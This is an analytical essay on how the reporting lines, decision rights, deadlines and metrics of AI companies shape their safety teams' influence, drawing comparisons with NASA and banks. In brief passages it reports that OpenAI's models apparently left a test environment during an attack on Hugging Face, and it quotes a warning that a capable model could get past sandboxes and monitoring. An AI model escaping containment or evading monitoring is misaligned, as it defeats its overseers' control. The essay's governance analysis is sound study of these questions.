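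Anthropic can reply that the promise was always conditional. The previous version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. But GovAI notes that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and had to invoke an exception to weaken them if competitors were careless. The policy now assumes that competitors will be careless, so Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

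GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but became more positive, mainly because Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on its risks. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. That seems logically right to me, and how hard Anthropic campaigns is a test of how seriously it takes its own explanation.

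Concern about safety can also intensify a race, as Anthropic's reasoning shows. A company that considers its rivals reckless has more to lose from their success than one that only wants their customers. In the model's terms, its enmity is higher, which leads to less caution. Its safety staff may agree that the company must not fall behind, which leaves nobody to argue for the delay.

### Safety as a selling point

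Safety can also bring in money. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" that helps it win customers, partnerships and good employees. The company may also have more say in future regulation and suffer less damage to its reputation after an accident.

In the first example above, the company refused a delay that would have cost it $60 million and saved it $10 million. If the additional tests would also persuade cautious customers to bring it more than $50 million of profit, it should wait, even if the rival and the company's 10% share of the loss stay the same. The sales department would then have a reason to support the safety team.

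It is unclear how often this happens. Williams and colleagues mention the premium in a footnote but don't try to measure it. Anthropic has announced that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG will make Claude available to its workforce of more than 276,000. A firm that handles confidential accounts has good reasons to want a reliable and secure model, but it also wants one that is good at the work, and the announcement doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

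Customers are also likely to pay only for certain kinds of safety. A bank will pay to prevent a model from leaking its data or deleting its files. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a virus, because the bank would bear little of the harm. Selling safety should therefore help product-safety and security teams more than teams that study catastrophic risks or the control of future systems.

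### How much competition explains

The best evidence for the effect of competition comes from comparing the same company at different times. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months when it was well ahead, and reportedly gave testers only days with o3 when rivals were close. Automation accounts for some of the difference, but the race model does predict shorter testing when rivals are closer.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI compete for many of the same customers and researchers, but they differ widely in how many safety staff they employ and how much say those staff have over a release. Safety staff number from about 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. Google DeepMind's safety teams were growing quickly in 2023, while OpenAI was refusing Superalignment's requests for computing power. xAI's late start might explain some of its neglect, since people who fall behind take more risks,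 but OpenAI was among the leaders when it closed Superalignment. Rivalry alone can't account for differences this large, so the people in charge and the rules they work under must matter too.

The timing of the closures is another problem for this explanation. Meta closed Responsible Innovation after its revenue fell, and Twitter laid off its machine-learning ethics team during company-wide cuts, both before the release of ChatGPT set off the race in generative AI. Saving money is a different motive from releasing a model sooner, even though competitors may have caused the fall in advertising revenue. Cost-cutting threatens any team that brings in no revenue.

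Microsoft's Ethics and Society team is the clearest case of competitive pressure among the eight teams that Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly closed between 2022 and 2026. An executive told the team's members that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Competition plausibly also contributed to the closures of Meta's Responsible AI team and OpenAI's Superalignment team. It explains little about the two closures in 2022. There isn't enough evidence to say whether it contributed to the closures of OpenAI's AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams.

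Competition explains a lack of influence better than it explains closures. A team of 25 researchers at $1 million each costs $25 million a year, little more than a one-week delay costs in the first example. A company worried only about its rivals could keep the team, publish its papers and refuse its requests for more time. It would have a stronger competitive reason to break up the team if the members could be building products instead, or if they needed a large share of the company's computing power.

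## Reporting lines, decision rights and embedding

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind face much the same rivals, but a researcher who found a dangerous fault a week before launch would have to persuade different people at each company. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides after hearing a panel's advice, while at Anthropic a safety official shares the decision. The researcher's chances of persuading them depend on whom the safety team reports to, whether it can block a launch or only advise, what it knows and when, and who controls its budget.

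### Why independence and involvement conflict

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven people on board. David Woods, who studies how organisations handle risk, was among the researchers who tried to work out what kind of safety office NASA should have had. In *How to Design a Safety Organization* (2006), he argued that such an office must be independent, involved, informed and informative.

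An independent safety office can challenge what senior managers take for granted. An involved one takes part in everyday decisions, such as granting exceptions to technical standards or judging whether a system is ready. An informed one finds out for itself how people actually do the work and where the weaknesses are. An informative one gets what it learns to people who can act on it, and they change what they do as a result.

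It is hard for a safety team to be both independent and closely involved in development. Staff who help build a system every day learn a lot about it, but they also share its deadlines, like the people they work with and may have to judge their own decisions. A separate team can object more freely, but it hears about problems late and knows less than the engineers it is arguing with.

A team prevents harm only if it finds a fault in time and then presses its objection. The figures here are invented:

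| Type of team | Finds the fault in time | Presses the objection | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Embedded staff, research manager decides their pay | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Embedded staff, head of safety decides their pay | 75% | 80% | 60% |

The separate team and the ordinary embedded team do about equally well, for opposite reasons. The arrangement in the last row does better because a company can choose separately where safety staff work and who promotes them. That advantage disappears if the head of safety can't protect someone who has annoyed the research department, because the arrangement then works like the one in the row above.

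### OpenAI's chain of advice and decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee decides, and a board committee oversees them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

The advisory group is not very independent. The executives who receive its advice also choose its members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says members serve one-year terms to bring in fresh perspectives. That's sensible, but the short terms also mean that executives never have to dismiss a troublesome member, because they can wait a few months and appoint someone else. The group does better on involvement, since its members are leaders from different parts of the company.

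The group has no veto, but it has two other rights that may matter more than its recommendations. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The framework attaches consequences to the second judgement. If the group finds that a model is Critical, for example, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. An executive who ignored that finding would be breaking a published rule, not just rejecting advice.

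Executives can change the rule, however. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but its opinion is another recommendation to the same executives.

On paper the group is well informed, since it has the reports and deeper tests and can also consult outside experts. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. But the framework sets no minimum time between a report and a launch. A panel that received every document on Friday for a Monday launch would be badly informed, which is roughly what OpenAI's testers feared with GPT-4o. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Safety staff would then have documentation to examine much earlier,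 though the company was still working on the rules.

The framework also makes the chief executive or designee responsible for "resourcing" the work, but it sets no minimum budget or amount of computing power. Superalignment's unsuccessful requests for chips show that managers can limit a team by withholding resources, without ever overruling its findings.

The most independent body is the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. It originally included Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to oversee. In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee would become independent and be chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora.

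The committee can delay a launch, which is a stronger decision right than the advisory group has. But the committee hears about safety tests from the company's leadership, which makes it the body furthest from the work. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he couldn't say whether it had ever stopped or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often it uses its power.

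Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. In October 2024, the company gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He is senior enough to be hard to ignore, and he knows the models well. But as chief science officer he is closely involved in the research whose safety he judges, so he has little independence from it. Anthropic's separate internal reviewers partly make up for this, although they only criticise the report and don't vote on the launch. Anthropic's board normally learns of the decision afterwards, whereas OpenAI's committee can step in beforehand.

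Outside raters have mostly scored what companies write down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study, gave OpenAI 75% for explaining its governance structure, but gave no company more than 35% overall. OpenAI's 75% seems fair, since its framework is unusually clear about who decides. But a company would deserve the same mark for clarity whether or not its safety panel had a veto, as long as its framework clearly said which. The score therefore helps readers find out how a company makes decisions, but not judge how much power its safety staff have.

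### OpenAI merges safety with research

Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had already written to staff about a reorganisation in which the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment. Glaese became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

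Chen argued that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster than before, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". This is a good reason to bring the two groups together. A separate team has to learn what is new about each model before it can test it properly. If that takes two weeks, the team spends a month of the year on it when there are two releases, but almost half the year when there are 12. Staff who have followed a model since the start of training can skip most of this.

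*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a hostile commentary in the newsletter aidatumpoint, argued that the new structure mattered more than the number of safety leaders who had left. The newsletter puts Glaese under Chen, which is plausible since Chen announced the change. If so, a specialist's worry about a model must pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reaches Altman. If each of them passes on four worries in five, roughly half reach Altman. The advisory group offers a second route, but only for models that the framework covers.

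The merger also changes who settles disagreements. If the research staff want to launch on Monday and the safety staff want another two weeks, and the two groups have different bosses, the bosses argue and the chief executive probably hears both sides. When both groups answer to Glaese, Glaese can settle it alone. That could be very good for safety, because Glaese has a background in alignment and can change a research plan without asking permission. But it depends heavily on one person, who is also responsible for the research schedule. A successor who cared less about safety would have the same power, and executives might never learn about the disagreement.

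Stan points out that in July OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. The safety staff were therefore probably not very independent of research beforehand, so it is easy to exaggerate how much independence they lost.

Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* offers two interpretations. The generous one is that AI is an immature industry and the points where safety checks are needed keep moving. The less generous one is that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster and found a justification afterwards. Gizmodo concedes that there is no direct evidence for the second, and the expensive delays OpenAI accepted in August are mild evidence against it. But those delays followed the attack on Hugging Face and might have happened under almost any reporting line.

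### The dispute over Preparedness

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of bringing together all the evidence on catastrophic risk. The team would run evaluations, forecast new risks and send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. It would also collect proposed safeguards from other teams, including security and Superalignment, and organise safety drills.

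The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns no tasks to a Preparedness team. It makes the advisory group and the head of the safety organisation responsible for carrying out the framework. OpenAI could therefore close the Preparedness team without breaking its own policy. A company may cite a published framework as a sign of commitment even if the framework doesn't require it to keep a particular safety team.

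The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed the team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies. According to TNW's summary, nobody seemed to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. TNW's main objection was that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original report. It now understood that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed Preparedness and that nothing else about the team had changed. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

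These accounts may describe the same arrangement. If a team loses its head and its specialists now report to the head of the whole safety organisation, a journalist can reasonably call it disbanded and the company can reasonably say it still exists. The name matters less than who now compares the results on biological, cyber and self-improvement risk. At OpenAI that person is Jain, to whom the leaders of all three areas report. Jain has the authority to compare them but also has to run every other part of safety systems, whereas Scandinaro was responsible only for preparedness.

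OpenAI's framework gives a reason for someone to compare results across risk areas. A model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which OpenAI warns could compromise its ability to track and reduce "all other risks". The attack on Hugging Face had just shown that OpenAI's models could leave a test environment. After an incident like that, the cyber specialists have plenty to do, but someone also has to ask whether last month's biological results are still reliable. The Safety Advisory Group could ask, but it is a committee whose members have other jobs.

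The reported closure came during a wider leadership change at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer, and the heads of ethics and safety among those who left within about a month. Because many of those leaving did not work on safety, the departure of one more leader is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted less safety work.

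### Google moves a team to global affairs

Google, by contrast, moved safety staff further from the models that summer. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September and join global affairs, which handles the company's lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions a fear that the team would lose access.

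Both fears are reasonable, and together they suggest that the team could fall short on both of Woods's conflicting criteria. It would be less involved, because it would no longer belong to the organisation that trains the models. It also wouldn't gain much independence, because a policy department is partly responsible for how Google looks to governments, so a team there might find it easier to say that a model will be embarrassing than that it is dangerous.

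Google had made almost the opposite move two years earlier. *Building for our AI future* (2024) announced that Google was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It isn't clear how many of the same people moved again in 2026. But if being close to the models was an advantage in 2024, Google needed a good reason to give it up, especially as the models had become far more capable.

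One possible reason for the move is that a companywide department may have more say over products that DeepMind doesn't build. Being near the lawyers and policy staff could also help a team whose findings increasingly have legal consequences. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three engineers said that DeepMind was losing some of its separation from Google and that power was moving from London to California. Staying in the lab might have protected the team less than it would have a few years earlier.

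Google had also placed a team in global affairs before. Its Responsible Innovation team, which is unrelated to Meta's team of the same name, checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the team belonged to a compliance office within global affairs. By early 2024 it had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. This history gives little reason for confidence that the larger team will do well in global affairs, though it is only one case and the earlier team's troubles may have had nothing to do with its department.

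The move could be harmless if the team kept its access to unreleased models and its place in launch decisions. But the team can now lose both more easily, because the people who train the models no longer need to treat its members as colleagues.

### The case for embedding

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each defended a reorganisation by saying that safety staff should work more closely with the people who build products. The argument for embedding is strong, though critics often treat it as an excuse.

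Most faults are easiest to fix early. Anthropic could discard three days of training on Mythos Preview because staff noticed the model's strange behaviour almost immediately. A separate team that first saw the model a month later would have had to ask managers to discard a month of work, and they would probably have looked for a less disruptive fix. Embedded staff also hear about problems that never get into a report, such as an engineer's unhappiness with a test or a result that looked too good.

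Shared goals also help, because researchers have less reason to hide a problem from a colleague who will help solve it than from an inspector who may delay the launch. If the two have worked together for months, the launch meeting should contain few surprises, and nobody should have to win a last-minute argument. A separate team can easily spend years writing recommendations that product teams decline, as happened to many of the responsible AI staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues.

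This argument is strongest when the remedy is a better model or filter, and much weaker when the remedy is to delay the release. An embedded researcher who thinks a model shouldn't be released has to ask their manager to miss the manager's own target, and the same manager will write their next performance review.

### The case for a separate team

A safety team outside the product department can object more freely because its boss has no launch date to meet. It can also protect its members' time. In a product department, some feature always needs one more engineer this week, while a test for a danger that may never appear can usually wait. Each delay is reasonable, but after a year of delays nobody is working on the test. A team with its own budget has to decide openly to stop the work.

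The other advantage is that someone is responsible for risks across all departments, and can notice if an attacker could combine small weaknesses that different departments each thought tolerable.

I think whether to embed safety staff in product and research teams should depend on the kind of work they do. Alignment research and abuse prevention change how a model or product behaves, so the people who do them need to be close to it. Dangerous-capability evaluations and advice on whether to launch are judgements about other people's work, so the people who make them need more distance. Embedding everyone helps a lot with the first kind of work but is risky for the second. The opposite mistake is to keep safety staff so separate that they learn about a model only a week before its public release.

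### NASA's safety offices

The Columbia accident is a well-studied case of a safety organisation whose staff attended the right meetings but had little influence. During the launch, a piece of foam hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the damage, but managers never obtained them. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, 16 days after launch.

NASA safety staff attended the meetings where managers and engineers discussed the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that they went along with the analysis when they should have questioned it, and blamed this more on their position than on their characters. The shuttle programme paid for the safety offices that were supposed to check it, and those offices couldn't do detailed analyses of their own. They could either approve the engineers' work or argue in a meeting where "the other side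 almost always has more information and analytic capability".

In Woods's terms, NASA's safety staff were involved only in that they attended meetings. They weren't independent, because the programme controlled their money. They also weren't well informed, so they had little to tell anyone. Attending a launch meeting is therefore poor evidence that safety staff have influence.

The investigators wanted NASA's headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff and to fund safety separately, but they did not recommend moving everyone to a distant office. They also wanted an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to own the technical requirements and decide on all exceptions to them. These arrangements are close to the last row of the table above, in which staff work near the engineers but somebody else decides their careers.

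The report also gives failure rates for a more independent system. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, checks the US Air Force's rockets and gives its own written verdict on whether each one is ready. The investigators put the failure rate for those launches at 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Independent checking can't account for all of this fivefold difference. The Air Force may also have used more proven rockets and spent more on each launch.

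NASA was on a tight schedule because managers had promised to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, but it was not racing a commercial rival. So safety staff can lose their influence even without competition for customers, if the people they are supposed to check control their budget and know more than they do. This is the part of the comparison that best applies to AI companies, where the same weaknesses are common.

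Other parts of the comparison with the shuttle programme apply less well to AI companies. NASA launched a few shuttles a year and could in principle inspect each one for months, while an AI company may change a model every week. Engineers also understood how a shuttle could fail much better than AI developers understand how a model could. Investigators who know that an accident happened will also find warnings that were harder to recognise at the time.

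### Banks and their risk officers

Banks provide better statistics, because there are many of them and they all went through the same financial crisis. A bank's chief risk officer has a job rather like a head of safety's. Traders and lenders want to make profitable deals, and the risk officer has to object when a deal could cost the bank too much.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and was paid well compared with the chief executive. The index also reflected how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They measured how badly each bank's shares did on the worst 5% of trading days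 each year.

Banks that had a high score before the crisis had less of this extreme risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower risk in the next. This order makes it less likely that banks appointed stronger risk officers only after they had become safer.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) looked more directly at reporting lines in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. They compared US banks' return on equity and their share returns from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks did significantly better if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

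An independent board may therefore be of little use if it hears about risk only from the chief executive. OpenAI could face this problem because its safety committee, though formally independent, relies on briefings from the company's leadership. Giving the head of safety a regular private meeting with the committee would take little effort and would probably help.

Both studies were observational. A cautious bank may appoint a powerful risk officer and also make safer loans, in which case an effect of the bank's general caution would look like an effect of the officer's position. Ellul and Yerramilli's comparisons over time reduce this problem but can't remove it, because a bank that becomes more cautious may make both changes at once. Few banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, so Aebi and colleagues' result could also depend on a small number of unusual banks.

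Banks have decades of data on bad loans, so a risk officer can estimate how much a danger would cost. A head of safety at an AI company often can't, and may need more formal power to make up for weaker evidence. The bank studies measure whether a bank protected its own shareholders, but an AI model may harm strangers without hurting the company's share price. The studies are therefore decent support for the idea that a risk officer's rank and reporting line affect decisions, but they don't show how much harm to the public a better reporting line at an AI company would prevent.

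### Internal audit

Banks, like many large companies, divide responsibility for risk among "three lines of defence". The managers who take risks have to control them. Risk and compliance staff set limits and challenge those managers. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board, which approves the auditors' budget and appoints their head.

Schuett (2023) applied this division to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*. Researchers and product developers would manage the risks of their own work, safety and compliance staff would oversee them, and an audit team would check both. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he argued that such a team would give the board a source of information other than management.

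OpenAI's merger makes an internal audit of the safety process more useful, because the people who build models and the people who challenge them now share a vice president. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside security audits and for investigations when an employee reports a breach, but not for an internal audit of this kind. Anthropic's internal reviewers do something similar when they criticise a Risk Report, although they examine the company's argument about risk more than whether its staff followed the procedure.

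Auditors could check whether the testers used the right version of the model, how many days the advisory group had to read the results, and whether anyone removed a warning from the report before it reached senior managers. They could do this without knowing whether the model could help someone make a virus. They would usually find problems too late to stop that launch, but managers who know that auditors will check the dates have a reason to give the group enough time to read the report.

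## Launch deadlines, performance metrics and reorganisations

A safety team can lose influence even at a company where nobody opposes it. For example, a product manager might agree that a new feature needs a bias test, but the test takes two weeks, the launch is in ten days, and the manager's next promotion depends on how many people use the feature by the end of the quarter. The manager might then promise to run the test after the launch. If the company reorganises a month later, the manager's successor may not know about the test or the people who asked for it.

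*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) contains many accounts of this kind. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, some found through referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations, and interviewed 25. Most of the 25 worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and the researchers included them to learn how other staff saw the ethics workers.

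The ethics workers mostly found product teams agreeable, though some engineers became defensive or treated ethics as somebody else's problem. The workers also struggled because launches took priority over their work, its results were hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on.

Many people refused an interview, often because of a non-disclosure agreement or advice from company lawyers, so it is hard to know how typical the 25 who agreed were. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may also have had the most to fear from talking.

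### Launches come first

Product managers decided how engineers spent their time. A fairness evaluation might need a new dataset, or people to relabel an old one, and ethics workers without a budget for this had to ask the product team to pay. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. One interviewee said teams were never hostile to suggestions but would reply that they had no time and had to launch.

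Product teams also tended to ask for advice late, often after they had trained the model. By then, addressing a safety concern may mean retraining the model and missing the launch, and the person who raises it looks like the cause of the delay. An interviewee with a background in philosophy thought earlier involvement would remove most of the anger, but wondered why teams came to ethics review so late.

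One possible reason product managers don't consult responsible AI teams is that they don't know whom to ask. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is far too small for a reliable percentage, but the result is surprising for companies that advertise their responsible AI work.

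Some managers know about the team and see no need for it. A director at a large company told the researchers that a small team couldn't audit every product, and that his company reviewed its launches anyway. He was right about the small team, but his confidence in the reviews seems misplaced, because academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

In 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people at eight companies, who described similar conflicts over schedules. Product teams planned between two weeks and three months ahead, while ethics teams needed much longer to build tests and collect data. A project that needs a product team's help for a year therefore has to survive at least four rounds of planning. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each round, it has a 41% chance of surviving four.

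An applied scientist who joined a major launch to reduce its risks recalled being told "You have 3 months before we ship", whatever the scientist found. The company did have well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Deadlines also encouraged quick fixes. One company introduced a list of blocked terms so hastily before public demonstrations of new products that it broke other systems.

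These ethics teams could appeal to legal compliance or product quality, or they could wait for a crisis. During elections and public scandals, product teams allowed changes that they would normally have resisted. One engineer turned an emergency measure for sensitive content into a longer project.

These methods work best on problems the company already had a reason to solve. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect the product team's main targets. A manager of fairness work said there was "virtually no way" to fix a problem that carried no near-term legal risk if the remedy would seriously hurt the product's results. A team can therefore have many successes and still have little influence over decisions where safety and profit conflict.

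### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The interviewees' complaints are very common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2018 to August 2025, that collected evidence from people who do or deal with responsible AI work in companies. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They read all the studies without help from generative AI.

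In more than 120 of the papers, about three quarters, the researchers mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Many described severely understaffed teams. Designers, policy staff and people who work with users were especially scarce, and managers tended to put the main model ahead of fairness testing when assigning engineers. Some practitioners only had time to check systems superficially. Staffing was somewhat better in studies from 2024 and 2025, but responsible AI still had far fewer people than core development.

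Start-ups seemed to do worse than large companies. Their staff often recognised that they should check a model for bias, but the companies were trying to survive and had no dedicated team for it. Deng and colleagues cite only six studies for this comparison, so it is less certain than the general finding about priorities.

The share of companies with this problem may differ from the three quarters of studies that report it, because several research groups may have interviewed staff at the same few firms. The evidence also consists mainly of what people told researchers. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, three observed people closely at work and two ran controlled experiments. Staff in any department may believe that managers undervalue it, and a study of sales training might well find similar complaints. Still, so many independent studies are good evidence that the problem is real,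 but they can't show how much worse it is for safety staff than for others.

The review also found progress. In the early studies, developers sometimes discovered bias by accident or began a fairness check after a casual chat with colleagues. Since 2023, more companies have had standard tests, specialised jobs and tools that staff use. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing different people in different years, but taking ethics more seriously does not necessarily mean assigning more staff to it.

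Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. An employer is unlikely to want them to exaggerate the industry's neglect of responsible AI, so loyalty probably doesn't explain their main finding, but their account of progress deserves a little more caution.

### Paying for the task that managers can measure

Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that their companies judged teams by "North Star" metrics, the few numbers managers treat as the main signs of success, such as revenue or monthly users. One said quarterly goals get in the way no matter how much people want to do a good job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), explains why this can happen without laziness or bad intentions.

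In their model, an employee has two tasks. The employer can measure the results of one of them, at least roughly, but not the results of the other. The employee's pay is

*S* = α*x* + β,

where *S* is total pay, *x* is the measured result, α is the extra pay for each unit of it, and β is a fixed salary. The second task doesn't appear in the formula, because the employer has no number for it.

The model assumes that an hour of either task is equally tiring, and that people will happily work a certain number of hours without a bonus. If there is no bonus, the employee earns the same however they divide those hours, so they are willing to divide them as the manager asks. If the measured task carries even a small bonus, every hour moved to it earns more money for no more effort, so the employee moves all of them. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary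 with no bonus.

Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week, spending 30 building features and 10 testing for possible harms. An hour of features is worth $100, and an hour of testing prevents $300 of harm on average. The company then introduces a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of features. To earn more, the engineer stops testing and spends 45 hours a week building features.

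| | Fixed salary | Bonus for features |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on features | 30 | 45 |
| Hours on safety tests | 10 | 0 |
| Value of features | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Harm prevented | $3,000 | $0 |
| Total value | $6,000 | $4,500 |

The total value of the engineer's work has fallen by a quarter, but the managers see only that output has risen by half. They will probably conclude that the bonus worked well.

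The bonus may even benefit the company. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, the tests were worth $300 a week to it, and the engineer's work was worth $3,300 before the bonus. With the bonus, the company gets $4,500 of features and pays out $900, which leaves $3,600. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the employer wants both tasks done, but a company that escapes most of the harm may have little reason to correct metrics that look like a management mistake.

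Real engineers rarely abandon testing completely, because they have consciences and professional pride. Rewarding work on accuracy can also increase testing for bias, because someone who has set up an experiment to measure an AI system's accuracy may need only another hour to check it for bias. The model therefore predicts the direction in which effort shifts better than the size of the shift.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with stronger bonuses for the first. This is an argument for a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launches. It also suggests a risk in embedding safety researchers in product teams, since a researcher who has to meet a product team's targets has the same two tasks as the engineer in the example.

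A separate team can find problems, but product engineers still have to fix them. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over reducing them. This would make sense if product teams have little reason to refuse a measurement but risk missing their own targets when they make a fix. Some ethics teams tried to share performance goals with product teams, which would give both a reason to finish the fix.

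Metrics also affect how much evidence a safety team needs. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find proof that it would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He compared this to predicting the future and saw no such proof during his internship. The company could easily measure a fall in engagement, but its data systems were poorly suited to tracing harm in the outside world.

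Fairness work does not always conflict with performance metrics. Product teams often feared that it would make a model less accurate, but an interviewee who worked in trust and safety said this did not happen in practice. A small trial would settle such a dispute faster than an argument about values.

### Credit for harm that never happened

Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their article, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from an engineer at a car company. They had spent a decade studying why companies fail to improve the way they work, with more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries such as cars, oil and semiconductors.

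A factory that is behind schedule can fall into a "capability trap" by skipping maintenance and running its machines for longer. Output rises at once, but the machines deteriorate over the following months. When they start to break down, the factory falls further behind and has even less time for maintenance.

Managers can easily learn the wrong lesson from this. In one of the article's examples, a manager pressures workers to each spend six more hours a week on production. They gain two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees all six hours and concludes that the workers had been slacking, and so overestimates the effect of harder work by a factor of three.

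An AI company could launch its next model sooner by postponing work on its safety tests, and nothing would seem to be missing. A year later the existing tests would be too easy for the latest models, and the safety staff would have to build new tests in the weeks before a launch. Executives might then reasonably complain that safety work is slow.

Companies in the trap also promote the wrong people. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that his company's culture rewarded heroes, and that he owed his own career to rescuing troubled programmes. Safety teams face a similar problem. The ethics workers in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues found that handling a crisis well was a very clear way to show why their company should invest in them. When a repair prevented harm, they had difficulty showing how much. A team that prevents every crisis may therefore find it harder to defend its budget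 than one that allows a few and handles them well.

The benefit of AI safety work is harder to measure than that of factory maintenance. Defective cars are common enough that managers can count them and see whether better maintenance reduced the number. Suppose a safety team halves the chance of a serious AI failure from 2% to 1% per launch. Over ten launches, the company has a 90% chance of avoiding any failure with the team and an 82% chance without it. Because a clean record is almost as likely without the team, executives can learn very little from one about whether the team is worth its cost.

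A company can produce better evidence by attacking a model with and without a new safeguard and comparing the results, or by counting the faults that testers found before release. Such evidence works well for frequent problems such as fraud or leaked data, but less well for rare catastrophes, where nobody knows how many of the faults would have led to harm.

### Repeated reorganisations

The intern who had to find proof of harm also had three bosses in his three-month internship. He couldn't access knowledge that would have helped him avoid repeating projects colleagues had already tried. In his view, companies treated their structure like a website, constantly making small changes to see which version improved the metrics.

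Reorganisations probably harm safety teams more than other teams. An engineer with a new manager still has a product, users and a deadline, whereas a safety worker who can't require anything from other teams depends on people who are willing to help. The staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed looked for product teams with a personal interest in ethics, and one researcher relied on "folk knowledge" to decide which systems to audit. A new manager doesn't automatically inherit that goodwill or knowledge.

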